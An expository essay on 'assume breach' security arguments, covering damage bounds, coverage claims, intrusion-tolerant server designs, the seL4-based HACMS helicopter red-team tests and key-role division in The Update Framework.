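# Security arguments that assume compromise: containment, detection, recovery and bounded damage

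## Why argue about security from the assumption that attackers get in?

Some arguments for the security of a computer system assume that attackers will take control of parts of it. *Compromise* here means that an attacker controls a component, credential or key and can make it act against its owner. The aim is then to show that the owner will contain, notice and repair the breach before the loss passes a stated limit, the *damage bound*. The approach grew out of work on fault-tolerant computers in the 1980s, and engineers have since called it intrusion tolerance, survivability and cyber resiliency. It is used alongside an older and more familiar kind of security argument, in which the defender commits to keeping attackers out.

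A small web shop, for example, might have a web server that displays the pages and takes orders, a database with the records of 40,000 customers, and a backup machine that copies the database every night. The owner might claim that no attacker will gain control of the web server. This is a *prevention claim*, which asserts that attackers will not compromise a given component. Or the owner might claim that if an attacker does gain control of the web server, at most 2,000 customer records will leak, and the shop will be selling again within 24 hours with no more than a day's orders lost. This is a *resilience claim*, which describes what happens to the system after an attacker has compromised a given component.

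A single break-in at the web server refutes the prevention claim, whatever the attacker does next, but only tests the resilience claim. The owner also commits to more by making the resilience claim, because it puts numbers on the losses that anyone can check afterwards. But unlike the prevention claim, it applies only after a break-in, so a shop that nobody attacks can go on believing a badly wrong resilience claim for years.

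### The parts of an assurance case

Either claim needs support, and engineers often present it as an *assurance case*. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system has a stated property in a stated environment. The *claim* is the statement at the top of the case. The *evidence* is whatever an outsider can inspect, such as settings, logs and test results, and the *argument* is the reasoning from the evidence to the claim. An *assumption* is a statement that the reasoning uses without supporting it. A *defeater* is a reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or the step between them.

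For the web shop, the argument might run as follows. The database releases at most 200 customer records an hour to the web server. An alarm goes off when the web server requests records in an unusual pattern, and a technician disconnects the server within ten hours of the break-in, which limits the loss to the 2,000 records in the claim. The web server holds no credential for the backup machine, so an attacker who controls it cannot damage the backups, and the staff have rebuilt the shop from the previous night's backup in less than a day. The evidence would be the database settings, the record of the alarm in trials and the log of the rebuilding drill.

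This argument may have several defeaters. The limit of 200 may apply to each connection, and an attacker may be able to open fifty. The setting would then be exactly as documented but would not limit the total, and the attacker could take the whole database in four hours. The staff may have run the drill on a database of a hundred invented customers, which would make it poor evidence about 40,000 real ones. An intruder may have taken 9,000 records last spring, in which case the claim has already failed once. Or one administrator's password may open all three machines, so an attacker who captures it on the web server can also reach the backups.

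The shared password is the most instructive of these because it shows that the argument still depends on keeping attackers out of some components. The owner no longer claims that attackers will stay out of the web server, but the argument holds only if the database enforces its limit and the backup machine stays clean. The components that must stay uncompromised for the argument to hold make up its *trusted base*. Conceding a breach of the web server removes it from that base, but the database and the backup machine remain.

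### Why concede the breach at all?

The prevention claim is hard for the owner to support. If the owner could support it, it would be the better claim to have, because a web server that is never compromised leaks nothing.

A defender has to close every route into a system because an attacker needs only one. Suppose a company has 200 routes (old programs, careless staff, suppliers with remote access) and closes each with 99 per cent reliability. If failures are independent, the chance that all 200 stay closed is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13 per cent. With 20 routes it would be about 82 per cent. This is only an illustration, since nobody has the true figures for a real network and real failures tend to cluster, but it shows how very good work on each route can leave a poor chance of closing them all.

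Login alone gives attackers several ways in. Deswarte and Powell, in *Intrusion Tolerance*, note that attackers can guess, crack or obtain passwords; forge, clone or steal tokens; and deceive biometric sensors. They also count privileged users among the possible intruders, and a corrupt administrator already has access.

Software also has flaws that nobody knows about. The shop's owner wrote almost none of the software on the web server and has no practical way to read all of it. *Intrusion Tolerant Software Architectures* (Dutertre, Riemenschneider and colleagues, 2001) argues that the complexity of modern software "virtually guarantees" vulnerabilities, and that defenders typically learn of a particular one by detecting an attack that succeeded. If so, firewalls and anti-virus programs guard mainly against attacks that have already succeeded against someone. In CyberScoop's *NIST engineering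 guide update provides advice for securing legacy IT systems*, Ron Ross, a security specialist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), similarly described the supply of unknowable vulnerabilities as effectively unlimited. Neither source offers measurements to support these judgements from experience, but software makers' constant stream of security patches is consistent with them.

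Testing the web server can reveal flaws, but it cannot show that none remain, because there are too many possible inputs. A routine that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2 to the power of 64 possible inputs, about 18 billion billion. Testing them all at a billion a second would take about 585 years, even though the routine is small and keeps no memory of earlier inputs. Testing a sample works well enough against accidents, because ordinary customers will almost never hit a flaw that only one input triggers. An attacker, however, looks for that input and sends it on purpose. Mathematical proof can cover every input at once, and engineers have done this for some small programs, which is one reason to want a small trusted base. Proving the absence of flaws in everything that runs beneath an ordinary web shop is a much larger undertaking.

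In *Intrusion-Resilient Middleware Design and Validation*, Verissimo, Correia and colleagues model an intrusion as an attack that succeeds in exploiting a vulnerability. Either is harmless without the other, so a defender can work on both, by blocking attacks and by removing vulnerabilities. Neither job ever finishes, because new attacks appear and programmers introduce new vulnerabilities or miss old ones. Tolerance deals with the intrusions that prevention misses. In their model, this means detecting an intrusion, recovering from it, or masking it (for example, by having several machines vote so that the honest majority outvotes the compromised one).

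For these reasons, the owner cannot establish that the shop's web server will withstand attack, though it may. The security argument is sounder without that premise, even if it happens to be true, because the premise is unsupported.

The people who developed this approach still saw a need for prevention, although it is reasonable to worry that assuming compromise could become an excuse not to patch. Verissimo and colleagues present tolerance as an addition to prevention, and point out that removing vulnerabilities increases the effort an attacker must spend on each machine. Ross told CyberScoop that defenders need to keep hardening the perimeter, and complained only that they had concentrated on it too much. Patching also matters for a technical reason, because an argument that tolerates the loss of one server fails if every server is compromised in the same week.

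### From a file system to a federal guideline

The first designs came from engineers who built computers to survive broken parts. In 1985 Joni Fraga and David Powell presented a file system meant to tolerate both faults and intrusions. *Fragmentation-Redundancy-Scattering*, a paper by Deswarte from about 1991, explains the technique. The system cuts each sensitive file into fragments so that a reader who holds several, but not all, of them learns nothing significant. It then copies every fragment and spreads the copies over machines in different places. An attacker who captures one machine gets only unrelated fragments, and if the attacker destroys them, copies survive elsewhere.

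Deswarte objected that the security designs of the day concentrated trust at one point, where a single intrusion or a bribed administrator could undo the security of the whole distributed system. For the servers that check logins, his remedy was to have several sites, each under a different administrator, decide separately whether to admit a user, and to follow the majority. A minority of corrupt administrators can then neither admit an impostor nor shut out a legitimate user. Deswarte states that individual administrators may be untrustworthy, provided they do not conspire.

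The analogy between intrusions and broken parts fails when failures are not independent. Disks mostly fail for separate reasons, so an engineer can estimate how rarely three will fail together. But an intruder who has found a flaw in one of three servers will try it on the other two. Verissimo and colleagues therefore warn that it is risky to make probabilistic assumptions about the number of independent failures when the faults are malicious.

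In 1997 Robert Ellison and colleagues at the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University, applied the idea to a system's purpose rather than its components. They defined survivability as the capability of a system to fulfil its mission, in a timely manner, in the presence of attacks, failures or accidents. Systems engineers still use this wording, which appears in the November 2025 release of SEBoK's *Survivability (glossary)*, part of an online reference work for the profession. Under this definition, a system can lose many machines and still be survivable if it does what its owner needs in time. Applying the definition therefore requires somebody to specify the mission. An attacker who copies the web shop's database and touches nothing else doesn't stop the shop taking orders but does expose customers' addresses, so whether the shop has fulfilled its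 mission depends on whether that mission includes keeping the addresses private.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) publicly adopted the assumption in December 2010, in the weeks after WikiLeaks began to release American diplomatic cables. Debora Plunkett, who headed the directorate that protects national security networks, told a forum, "We have to build our systems on the assumption that adversaries will get in," according to Fox News. She added that the most sophisticated adversaries would go unnoticed. Rash (2010), in *Taking Heed to NSA's Assumption on Security Breaches Is Sound First Step*, remarked that this was hardly a revelation to people in the field. He had a point, given the French work of 25 years earlier, but it was new for the NSA to say it.

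Plunkett went further and said that the agency had to assume that none of its components was safe. This is a sensible warning against complacency, but it can't support a conclusion that damage will be limited, because it allows for an attacker who controls every component, including the alarms and the backups.

MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, made this assumption a design principle. In *Cyber Resiliency Design Principles*, Bodeau and Graubart (2017) list "Assume Compromised Resources" as one of five strategic principles. The other four are to focus on common critical assets, to support agility and architect for adaptability, to reduce attack surfaces (the points at which an attacker can try to enter or extract something), and to expect adversaries to evolve. Reducing attack surfaces is largely preventive, so the list combines prevention with planning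 for compromise. Bodeau and Graubart argue that a separate set of principles is needed because the opponent they have in mind is persistent, stealthy and able to discover or even create new vulnerabilities. They consider principles from neighbouring disciplines such as reliability engineering insufficient because those disciplines do not start from such an opponent.

Both of them also worked on the NIST guideline that gave the assumption official standing, Special Publication 800-160, Volume 2. Its current revision, *Developing Cyber-Resilient Systems* (Ross, Pillitteri and colleagues, 2021), defines cyber resiliency as the ability to anticipate, withstand, recover from and adapt to trouble, and makes these four abilities its goals. Trouble includes accidents and natural disasters as well as deliberate attacks. In the web shop, anticipating would include making the nightly copies and rehearsing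 the rebuild. Withstanding would mean the shop keeps taking orders, perhaps with some functions switched off, while the attacker is still inside. Recovering is the rebuild, and adapting means changing the system or how people run it so that the next attacker faces a different setup.

Ross and colleagues start from the assumption that defenders cannot always keep a sophisticated adversary out, or quickly detect and remove one, however good the design and components. They also assume that the adversary may stay for a long time and may return after leaving, and that the defender may never be certain of having removed every trace. Sometimes, they write, the best a defender can do is slow the attacker's spread from machine to machine for long enough to finish the mission. They therefore list many techniques that work whether or not anyone detects the attack. The shop's limit of 200 records an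 hour is one of these, but by itself it only slows the leak, so the figure of 2,000 depends on the alarm. If nobody notices the intruder, all 40,000 records will be gone after 200 hours, a little over eight days.

The guideline lists goals, techniques and design principles, and each organisation selects those that suit it. Ross and colleagues say that their concepts assume a basic foundation of security and reliability, so this approach also relies on prevention. An organisation can follow the guideline well without stating a limit on its losses or arguing that such a limit will hold.

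### A habit, a test and a premise

People now use the phrase "assume breach" for several different things, and much confusion comes from treating evidence of one as evidence of another.

As a design habit, "assume breach" means asking what an attacker could do with each component, and then giving that component less power. MITRE's principle belongs here, as does most advice about zero trust, an approach in which a machine gets no access merely for being inside the company network. A habit can be useful, but it isn't a claim that could be true or false, so an owner who says "we assume breach" in this sense hasn't said how much the shop would lose.

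In an *assumed-breach test*, an organization gives a team of testers control of a component and observes how far they get. For example, the owner of an online shop might give the testers the web server's password on Monday and count the records they have obtained by Friday. The result is evidence only about what that team could do in that week from that starting point.

In a security argument, the assumption that attackers get in is the first half of a conditional, such as "if an attacker controls these components, then the loss stays below this limit." The assumption can support an assurance case only in this form, and someone has to write down exactly which components the attacker may control, with which credentials, and how many at the same time. The shop's owner has assumed only that an attacker controls the web server, so the argument does not cover an attacker who controls both the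 web server and the backup machine.

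## What must such an argument show, and what must it still assume?

The shop owner's claim, that an attacker who controls the web server will get at most 2,000 records, is one instance of a general form:

*For every combination of compromises on a stated list, and for every action open to an attacker who holds that combination, the loss over a period T stays at or below L.*

This is the *conditional claim*. L is the damage bound, and the combinations on the list are the *tolerated compromises*.

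The list has to contain combinations because losing two components together can be ruinous even when losing either one alone is harmless. If three sites vote on every login, as in Deswarte's scheme, the list can include any single site but no pair, since two corrupt sites outvote the honest one. The shop's backup machine can't go on the list even by itself, because it holds a copy of all 40,000 customer records.

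An argument that covers "every action" must include actions chosen to avoid detection. An attacker who knows that the shop's alarm reacts to unusual patterns can imitate ordinary trade, request 50 records an hour, and have 2,000 after 40 hours without setting it off. The owner's argument is therefore wrong as it stands, even if the database enforces its limit perfectly and the technician responds quickly.

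The period a limit covers matters too. The owner promised a loss of at most 2,000 records per break-in, but five break-ins in a year could leak 10,000 without breaking that promise. A yearly limit also needs a claim about how many break-ins there will be, which is a claim about prevention.

### The claim that compromises will stay on the list

If the owner repairs the alarm, the conditional claim becomes true, but it still doesn't apply to an attacker who controls the database as well as the web server. The owner also needs a *coverage claim* that no attacker will hold an unlisted combination at any time during the period.

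Writers of these arguments often omit the coverage claim or state it as an assumption. *Resolute* (Gacek, Backes and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the standard notation for assurance cases with an argument that a system is secure because its makers have dealt with each hazard on a list. The argument assumes that the list includes all the reasonable hazards. *Security Assurance Cases* (Mohamad, Steghöfer and Scandariato, 2020), a review of 51 papers, uses nearly the same assumption as its example of what belongs in an assumption box. Writing the assumption in a box shows reviewers what to question, but doesn't make it more likely to be true.

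*On the Resilience of Intrusion-Tolerant Distributed Systems* (Neves, Veríssimo and colleagues, 2009) calls a replicated system "exhaustion-safe" if it is assured never to have more failed machines than its designers assumed. The coverage claim asserts this property. A proof that a system works with up to two failed machines doesn't show that it is exhaustion-safe.

The two claims together give a limit on the chance of a large loss. Suppose the loss does pass L. Either the attacker held an unlisted combination at some point, or the attacker never did and the loss passed L anyway, in which case the conditional claim was false. The chance that at least one of two things happens is never more than the sum of their chances, so:

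P(loss above L) ≤ P(a compromise outside the list) + P(the conditional claim fails)

This holds whether or not the two failures are independent. If the shop's owner puts the yearly chance of an unlisted compromise at 3 per cent, and the chance that the conditional claim is wrong at 5 per cent, the chance of losing more than the limit is at most 8 per cent. The 5 per cent expresses doubt about a design, which is much harder to estimate than the frequency of an event, especially when the claim rests on a long chain of other claims.

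Powell (2004), in *Matching Distributed System Models to Reality*, uses a similar formula for fault-tolerant computers. He multiplies the probability that the system behaves correctly, given the designers' assumptions, by the probability that the assumptions hold, which he calls their coverage. He then adds a small term for the chance that the system behaves correctly even though an assumption has failed. With the shop's figures, the product is 0.95 times 0.97, or about 92 per cent, which agrees with a risk of about 8 per cent. Unless the designers can count on the added term, the probability of correct behaviour cannot exceed the coverage. If the true chance of an unlisted compromise is 20 per cent, even a flawless proof of the conditional claim gives the owner at most 80 per cent assurance.

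An obvious remedy is to lengthen the list, which lowers the chance of an unlisted compromise but makes the conditional claim harder to satisfy. If the list contains only the case in which no attacker controls anything, the conditional claim is close to trivial, and the whole risk lies in the chance of any compromise at all. The old promise to keep attackers out is therefore a special case of the general form. If the list contains every combination of compromised components, as under the NSA's assumption that no component is safe, no compromise can fall outside it, but no limit short of total loss can hold.

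Allowing for more kinds of failure can make a system less dependable. Powell compares machines that fail only by stopping with machines that may do anything, including sending false messages. Allowing for anything covers more of what could happen, but tolerating two failures then takes seven machines instead of three. Each extra machine can also fail, so he concludes that more permissive assumptions have higher coverage but don't necessarily make the system more dependable.

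Kopetz (2004) adds that designers should have a "never-give-up" strategy, a plan for when their assumptions about faults turn out to be false. For the shop, the plan might be to unplug everything if the database itself behaves strangely. This could greatly reduce the owner's losses, but it doesn't improve the bound, which counts every unlisted compromise as a failure.

### Containment, detection, response and recovery

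The conditional claim is too large to support as a whole. For the shop, most of it depends on the calculation that gives 2,000 records, which is 200 an hour for ten hours. Suppose the ten hours allow seven for the alarm to sound and three for a technician to disconnect the server. The hourly rate, the seven hours and the three hours each need separate evidence.

The figure of 200 comes from *containment*, as does the claim that the attacker can't get from the web server to anything else. The owner needs an inventory of every connection and credential on the web server, preferably taken from the machine itself, because a network diagram shows only the intended design. The owner also needs a record of serious attempts to get past the limit, for instance by opening fifty connections at once.

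The seven hours come from *detection*. Trials are good evidence only if they include slow, careful thefts planned by people who know how the alarm works. The longest delay is the figure that matters, because an attacker who can choose the method will choose the one that takes longest to notice. If the alarm detected nine trial thefts within an hour and missed the tenth completely, the owner has no upper limit on the delay to use in the multiplication.

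*Response* accounts for the three hours. A timed drill at 3 a.m. on a Sunday is better evidence than one on a Tuesday morning. If the technician takes seven hours, the shop may lose 2,800 records even if containment and detection both work. The owner also has to show that unplugging the server ends the attacker's access, which it won't if the attacker has copied a password that works elsewhere.

An attacker can also use the response as a weapon. Valdes, Almgren and colleagues, in *An Architecture for an Adaptive Intrusion-Tolerant Server*, describe a web request with a tab character where a space should be. Two brands of server answered it normally and a third returned an error. A system that treats disagreement as a sign of intrusion would restart the third server, although nothing was wrong with it, and an attacker could send such requests repeatedly. An argument that claims to cover every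 action an attacker can take must therefore include setting off the alarms on purpose.

*Recovery* supports the other half of the owner's promise, that the shop will be selling again within 24 hours. The evidence for this is a full-size restoration, a reason to believe that the backup is older than the break-in, and some sign that the staff have closed the route the attacker used. Recovery does not help keep the leak within 2,000 records, since restoring a backup cannot undo a leak.

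Drills and trials test only the conditional claim about what happens once a compromise has occurred. Engineers who study hardware faults have long separated how well a system copes with faults from how often faults occur. In *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, Arlat, Costes and colleagues (1993) insert faults into a system, measure how well it copes, and then combine the result with a separate account of how often faults occur. Security arguments have weaker evidence on both questions. Nobody has a reliable rate for skilled attacks on a particular organization, and a success rate averaged over a sample of faults says little about how a system will fare against an attacker who looks for the cases it handles badly.

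### SRI's web server

*Design Assurance Arguments for Intrusion Tolerance* (Dawson, Levy and colleagues, 2002) uses a web server of this kind, built by SRI International, to show how designers could write down the argument that a system tolerates intrusions. Each piece of the argument has four parts: requirements, a description of the design, reasons for thinking the design meets the requirements, and the assumptions behind those reasons. Assumptions made at one level usually become requirements at the level below, so an assumption about a machine becomes a requirement on its software. Some assumptions are never supported, and in the paper's words the finished argument still depends on "an unestablished (but reasonable) set of assumptions".

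The server had to supply correct web pages without interruption, but it did not have to keep them secret. The designers reasoned that different web server programs have different flaws, so they put several of them behind a *proxy*, a machine that passes messages between the public and the servers. According to Valdes and colleagues, the prototype ran Apache on two operating systems, Microsoft's server on Windows 2000, and Netscape's server on Linux.

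The proxy rejects malformed requests and sends a cleaned-up copy of every other request to some of the servers. If enough of their answers agree, it forwards the page to the visitor. Otherwise, it asks more servers and reports the ones in the minority as suspicious. Monitoring programs watch the network for signs of an attack. The proxy also periodically asks each server to compute a checksum from one of its files and a new number, so that a server with an altered file can't replay an old answer. When the monitoring shows that an attacker has taken over a server, the system restarts it from a read-only copy of its operating system and data, which the attacker cannot have changed.

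Valdes and colleagues use the example of Code Red, a worm that attacked Microsoft's web server in 2001. If a variant gets past the monitors and the proxy's filter, it infects only the Microsoft machines, which are a minority. The infected machines return a wrong page or fail a challenge, and the system restarts them. Meanwhile, visitors get correct pages from the other servers.

Dawson and colleagues list three assumptions that the architecture needs if it is to tolerate the expected attacks: a majority of the servers are working properly at any one time, the proxy's rule for comparing answers delivers correct content, and attackers are very unlikely to compromise the proxy. They remark in a footnote that the last assumption, "obviously, is hard to meet".

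The majority assumption is another form of the coverage claim, because the tolerated compromises are those of a minority of the servers. Valdes and colleagues calculate the results for five servers, supposing that all captured servers return the same false page. With two captured, a proxy that asks all five never delivers the false page, while a proxy that asks only one delivers it 40 per cent of the time. With three captured, a proxy that asks one server delivers the false page 60 per cent of the time. Asking all five, the most cautious setting, then gives the worst result, because the proxy delivers the false page every time.

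The designers expected captured servers to stay in the minority for three reasons: varied software, detection and restarting. The variety was limited, since two of the prototype's four platforms ran Apache and a flaw in Apache could have affected both. The designers added detection and restarting after noticing that servers on a shared network could attack one another. Both measures therefore support the coverage claim as well as the conditional claim, because if they are slow, the attacker has time to capture a majority. Valdes and colleagues also concede that regular restarts fix no flaws and only limit the time an attacker has to exploit them.

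Their paper also assumes that attackers have no physical access to the machines. It assumes that all healthy servers give the same answer to the same request, which suits a catalogue or a news site better than a bank account. The design does not defend against insiders or floods of traffic. These limits are reasonable for a research prototype, but an operator who reused the argument for a real service would have to justify each one again.

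### A smaller trusted base

The operator of a single Microsoft web server has to claim that nobody will break into it. SRI's designers didn't have to claim this about any one of their servers, but they did have to claim it about the proxy. They also relied on the private network behind the proxy, the read-only copies and whatever orders the restarts. The argument still needs prevention claims, but they now apply to a smaller trusted base, where they are fewer and may be easier to support.

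The same thing happens in other designs. Gacek and colleagues wrote rules for arguing that no other program on a drone can alter a given program's memory. One rule requires a separate claim about every program that shares the memory. Another requires only that the program run on seL4, a small operating-system core that enforces the separation itself, so one claim about seL4 replaces many about ordinary programs. *An Intrusion-Tolerant Web Server based on the DISTRACT Architecture* describes another web server built to survive intrusions, and its protocols depend on a secure component distributed among the machines. In Powell's summary of a related project, the host computers may fail in almost any way, but the equivalent component is assumed to fail only by stopping, on the grounds that it is tamperproof.

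A sceptic can fairly object that this is a regress. A proxy checks the untrustworthy servers, but the proxy may be untrustworthy too, so something has to check it, and so on. SRI's designers did plan a version with three proxies that monitor one another and can survive the loss of one. One of the designers, Deswarte, had complained a decade earlier about designs that concentrate trust at one point, as the single proxy did. But the three proxies have to exchange votes, and the design assumes that their shared channel almost certainly delivers every message to all of them in the same order. This makes the cable and the equipment attached to it the new weak point.

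The regress can stop wherever the remaining component is simple enough to check properly. Suppose, for illustration, that programmers leave one exploitable flaw in every 10,000 lines of code, scattered at random. A web server and its operating system with 20 million lines between them would have about 2,000 flaws, and no amount of patching would be likely to remove them all. A proxy program of 5,000 lines would have half a flaw on average, which means about a 60 per cent chance of having none. Reviewers can read 5,000 lines several times, and mathematicians may be able to prove some of the program's properties. Valdes and colleagues make this point in economic terms, arguing that effort spent on securing the proxy brings a greater return than the same effort spent on the servers, and that other applications can reuse the result.

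I find the reply convincing as far as the code goes.

It is weaker on what lies beneath the code. SRI's proxy program ran on an operating system, which is also part of the trusted base and is far larger than the program. Dawson and colleagues point out that verifying code is not enough, and that the case should also give some reason to believe that the machine runs the verified code. Their support for the proxy included an independently written checker that watches whether the program follows its rules as it runs. Valdes and colleagues acknowledge that this checker misses low-level faults such as buffer overflows, in which an input that is too long overwrites neighbouring memory, so they used a protective compiler for those.

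Concentrating trust in a small base also makes its failure more serious. The proxy handles every request from the public, so an attacker who controls it can send visitors anything, even if the servers are intact. The probability bound shows when relying on the proxy is worthwhile. Suppose a single ordinary server has a 30 per cent chance of falling to an attacker in a year. If the proxy's chance is 2 per cent, the chance of losing a majority of the servers is 3 per cent, and the doubt about the rest of the argument is 5 per cent, then the risk is at most 10 per cent, which justifies the extra machinery. But if the proxy's operating system is as easy to break into as the ordinary server, the proxy alone brings the risk back to 30 per cent, and the operator has bought several more machines without reducing it.

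## How can damage be bounded once an attacker controls a component?

Bounding damage requires a reason why an attacker who controls one component can't do unlimited harm. With *isolation*, the compromised component can't reach the others. With *division of authority*, it can reach them but can't take the harmful action alone, because that requires several keys kept in different places. A *physical limit* is a part of the machinery, such as a relief valve, that keeps the harm below some level whatever commands the machinery receives.

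### A helicopter with hostile software on board

The web shop already has some isolation, since its web server holds no credential for the backup machine. Separating programs inside a single computer is harder, because they share a processor and memory. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) tried this in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme on two aircraft, a hobby quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, which is a 32-foot helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. Each aircraft had a flight computer for the controls and a mission computer for the camera and the radio link to the ground.

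Nothing separated the programs on the original helicopter from one another. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) reports that the programme's red team, professional testers whose job was to attack the aircraft, compromised it within an hour. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article about the technology behind the rebuilt version, adds that the team could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere.

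Boeing's engineers then rebuilt the mission computer on seL4, the small operating-system core, or kernel, that Gacek's rules for drones relied on. seL4 divides the computer into partitions. A program can use a piece of memory, or send a message to another program, only if it holds a *capability*, a reference to that object together with a set of rights over it. The kernel checks capabilities when programs make requests, and the processor's memory hardware blocks attempts to bypass the kernel. Boeing rewrote the critical software, including the part that checks whether a command comes from an authorised ground station. It left the camera software and the data recorder largely unchanged, each running on its own copy of Linux in its own partition. Testers could start their attacks from these partitions.

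According to Cofer and colleagues, the testers had all the design documents, analysis results, source code and finished programs. Fisher, in *DARPA's HACMS Program*, adds that they took part in design meetings and could run their own code in a legacy partition with full administrator rights. According to DARPA's *HACMS*, the team had six weeks to break into the rebuilt helicopter. After its first attempts failed, it received access to the camera partition but never broke out of it. Quanta Magazine (2016) dates the attempt to the summer of 2015.

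Cofer and colleagues quote the final report of the red team, who found no breach of isolation and no memory corruption in the verified components they assessed. The testers called the vehicles resilient against "most forms of attack", a strong result given how much they knew.

A demonstration with the quadcopter in April 2017 shows more clearly how much can be lost despite isolation. Rockwell Collins' *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017), the final report of the team that worked on both aircraft, describes how an attacker entered the camera's Linux system over Wi-Fi and searched memory for the encryption keys, but saw only blank regions. The attacker then ran a program that copies itself until it exhausts the computer's resources. Linux and the camera software crashed, but the quadcopter kept flying and responding to the ground station, and the operator restarted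 Linux within seconds. This design limits the damage to whatever is inside the compromised partition. That loss may be small, or it may be the whole mission if the aircraft was there to film something in those seconds.

DARPA also writes that the red team attacked the helicopter in flight, and that the agency was confident enough to risk the lives of two pilots. In Rockwell Collins's more modest account, the flight on 9 February 2017 included two attacks prepared in advance, and a safety pilot on board could override the mission computer. The flight showed that the rebuilt helicopter flew normally and withstood two known attacks. The weeks of testing on the ground are better evidence about isolation because the testers could choose their own methods.

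### What the kernel proof covers

The seL4 kernel has about 10,000 lines of code, few enough that its developers could go beyond review and testing and write mathematical proofs that a computer checks.

The basic proof establishes that the code never behaves in a way that its formal specification rules out. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* describes three further results, which hold if engineers have configured the system suitably:

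- *Authority confinement*: no component ever gains more rights than the access policy gives it.
- *Integrity*: no component can change data that the policy doesn't allow it to change.
- *Confidentiality*: no component can learn about another without permission.

These results cover every program that an attacker might run in a partition, including programs that no tester thought of.

However, the seL4 proofs assume that the hardware works as the developers modelled it. Rockwell Collins excludes attacks such as Rowhammer, in which a program reads some memory cells so often that bits flip in neighbouring ones. Trustworthy Systems, a research group that works on seL4, notes that the proof also assumes that a system has no devices that read and write memory directly, without going through the processor, or that any such devices behave well. The drivers for these devices therefore need proofs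 of their own.

Side channels are another gap. Two programs that share a processor can affect each other's speed, so one may be able to work out the other's secrets by timing its own operations. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* states that the confidentiality proof does not cover timing channels. The kernel's developers have built a countermeasure, but Liang (2025), in *Refining seL4's Accounting of Touched Addresses for Time Protection*, was still working on one part of the proof that it works. The helicopter uses a secret key to recognise its ground station, so an attacker who learned the key through a timing channel could send commands that the helicopter would accept as genuine.

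The proofs also apply only to particular versions of the kernel. The helicopter's old processor could not support Linux in a partition, so Boeing replaced it with an Intel Core i7 that has the necessary virtualisation features. According to an undated list of caveats from seL4, the proof for 64-bit Intel processors covers the kernel without those features and doesn't include the security results. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* reports the complete set of proofs only for ARMv7, a different family of processors. DARPA's statement that the testers "were mathematically guaranteed to remain stuck" in their partition is therefore too strong. The evidence for the helicopter was still far more than most systems have, but it consisted of proofs about a closely related kernel and a long series of failed attacks.

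In *Assessment Foundations for DARPA's CASE*, Sutton (2018) suggests that testers of a formally verified system look for places where the mathematical model and the real machine differ, and ask whether the developers proved the right properties. One of the two attacks in the 2017 flight shows why the choice of property matters.

### Harm through permitted messages

In the other attack, a device plugged into the data recorder's USB socket injected a virus designed to fold the camera away. The virus worked on the original helicopter, but on the rebuilt one seL4 confined it to the recorder's partition, from which it could not reach the camera.

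In the more revealing attack, Boeing altered the helicopter's camera software to imitate a product that someone had tampered with at the supplier. The helicopter has a mode in which it circles whatever point the camera is aimed at, so the camera software has to be able to send that point to the navigation software. The altered software sent a false point, on a mountain just outside the area where the helicopter was allowed to fly.

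Isolation could not stop this message, because the policy permitted it. The integrity result allows a sender to change the contents of the receiver's message buffer, since that is how messages are sent. The receiver then reads the false waypoint and uses its own legitimate authority to steer the helicopter towards it, and so towards the mountain. The proof still holds, because every step complies with the policy.

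A separate component called a geo-fence saved the helicopter. It compares the helicopter's position and speed with the edges of a permitted rectangle, and when the helicopter was about to cross an edge, the geo-fence ordered it to circle where it was. This limited the damage to the rectangle, but the false camera could still have led the helicopter to any point inside it while that mode was on.

The same problem affects every useful component. A camera program with no channel to anything else would be perfectly contained, but nobody could see its pictures. Once designers add a channel, the bound depends on the worst message an attacker can send through it. They can narrow the channel, as the quadcopter's designers did by letting the camera's Linux system pass only the outlines of detected objects to the rest of the computer. They can also check each message or its effects, as the geo-fence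 and the shop's limit of 200 records an hour do. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) combines seL4 with monitors that run during flight. But a check catches only harm that somebody has defined beforehand. Drawing a rectangle around the helicopter's test area was easy, but writing a rule that recognised every unwise flight inside it would be much harder.

Sometimes designers can't define the harm. Cofer and colleagues assumed that an authorised operator may give any order, including one that destroys the aircraft, because a military operator might have a good reason to give it. They concede that if an attacker takes over the operator's identity, "no straightforward mitigation is possible". They also excluded radio jamming from the claim, apart from requiring that the aircraft should respond safely when it loses contact.

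### Several keys instead of one

One way to limit the damage from a stolen identity is to limit what each identity can do. For example, a software update program will install almost anything that carries the right digital signature, which the developer makes with a secret key. If the signature requires only one key, a thief who has it and can answer the update program's requests can install any software on every customer's computer.

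*Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems* (Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues, 2010) describes two near-disasters from August 2008. An intruder broke into the server that signed software for Fedora, a version of Linux. At about the same time, another intruder got the signing system of Red Hat, a Linux company, to sign malicious copies of a widely used remote-login program. Red Hat believed that the key had never left its special hardware, but an attacker who can get any file signed doesn't need to steal the key.

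The Update Framework (TUF) is meant to survive the loss of some keys. It grew out of Thandy, an updater for the Tor anonymity network. According to Mathewson (2009), an attacker who controls Thandy's main server can at worst block updates, and users can tell that this is happening.

TUF divides the authority to issue updates among four roles, each with its own keys. The *targets* role signs the list of genuine update files, with a fingerprint of each. The *release* role signs a list of the current versions of the other lists, so that customers receive matching versions. The *timestamp* role frequently signs a short-lived note that identifies the latest release list. The *root* role signs the list of each role's keys. A customer's computer checks the timestamp note, then the release list, then the targets list, and installs a file only if every signature and fingerprint is correct.

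Samuel and colleagues consider three kinds of attack. The attacker may supply malicious software, replay old answers so that the customer never learns of a new security fix (a *freeze attack*), or combine files that were never on the server at the same time, perhaps adding an old and vulnerable component to a new program. The table gives their results for an attacker who can answer customers' requests and has stolen enough keys to sign for the roles in the first column.

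| Stolen roles | Malicious software? | Freeze attack? | Mismatched files? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timestamp | No | Until the release, targets or root file expires | No |
| Release | No | No | No |
| Targets | No | No | No |
| Timestamp and release | No | Until the targets or root file expires | Yes |
| Timestamp and targets | No | Until the release, targets or root file expires | No |
| Release and targets | No | No | No |
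| Timestamp, release and targets | Yes | Until the root file expires | Yes |
| Root | Yes | Yes | Yes |

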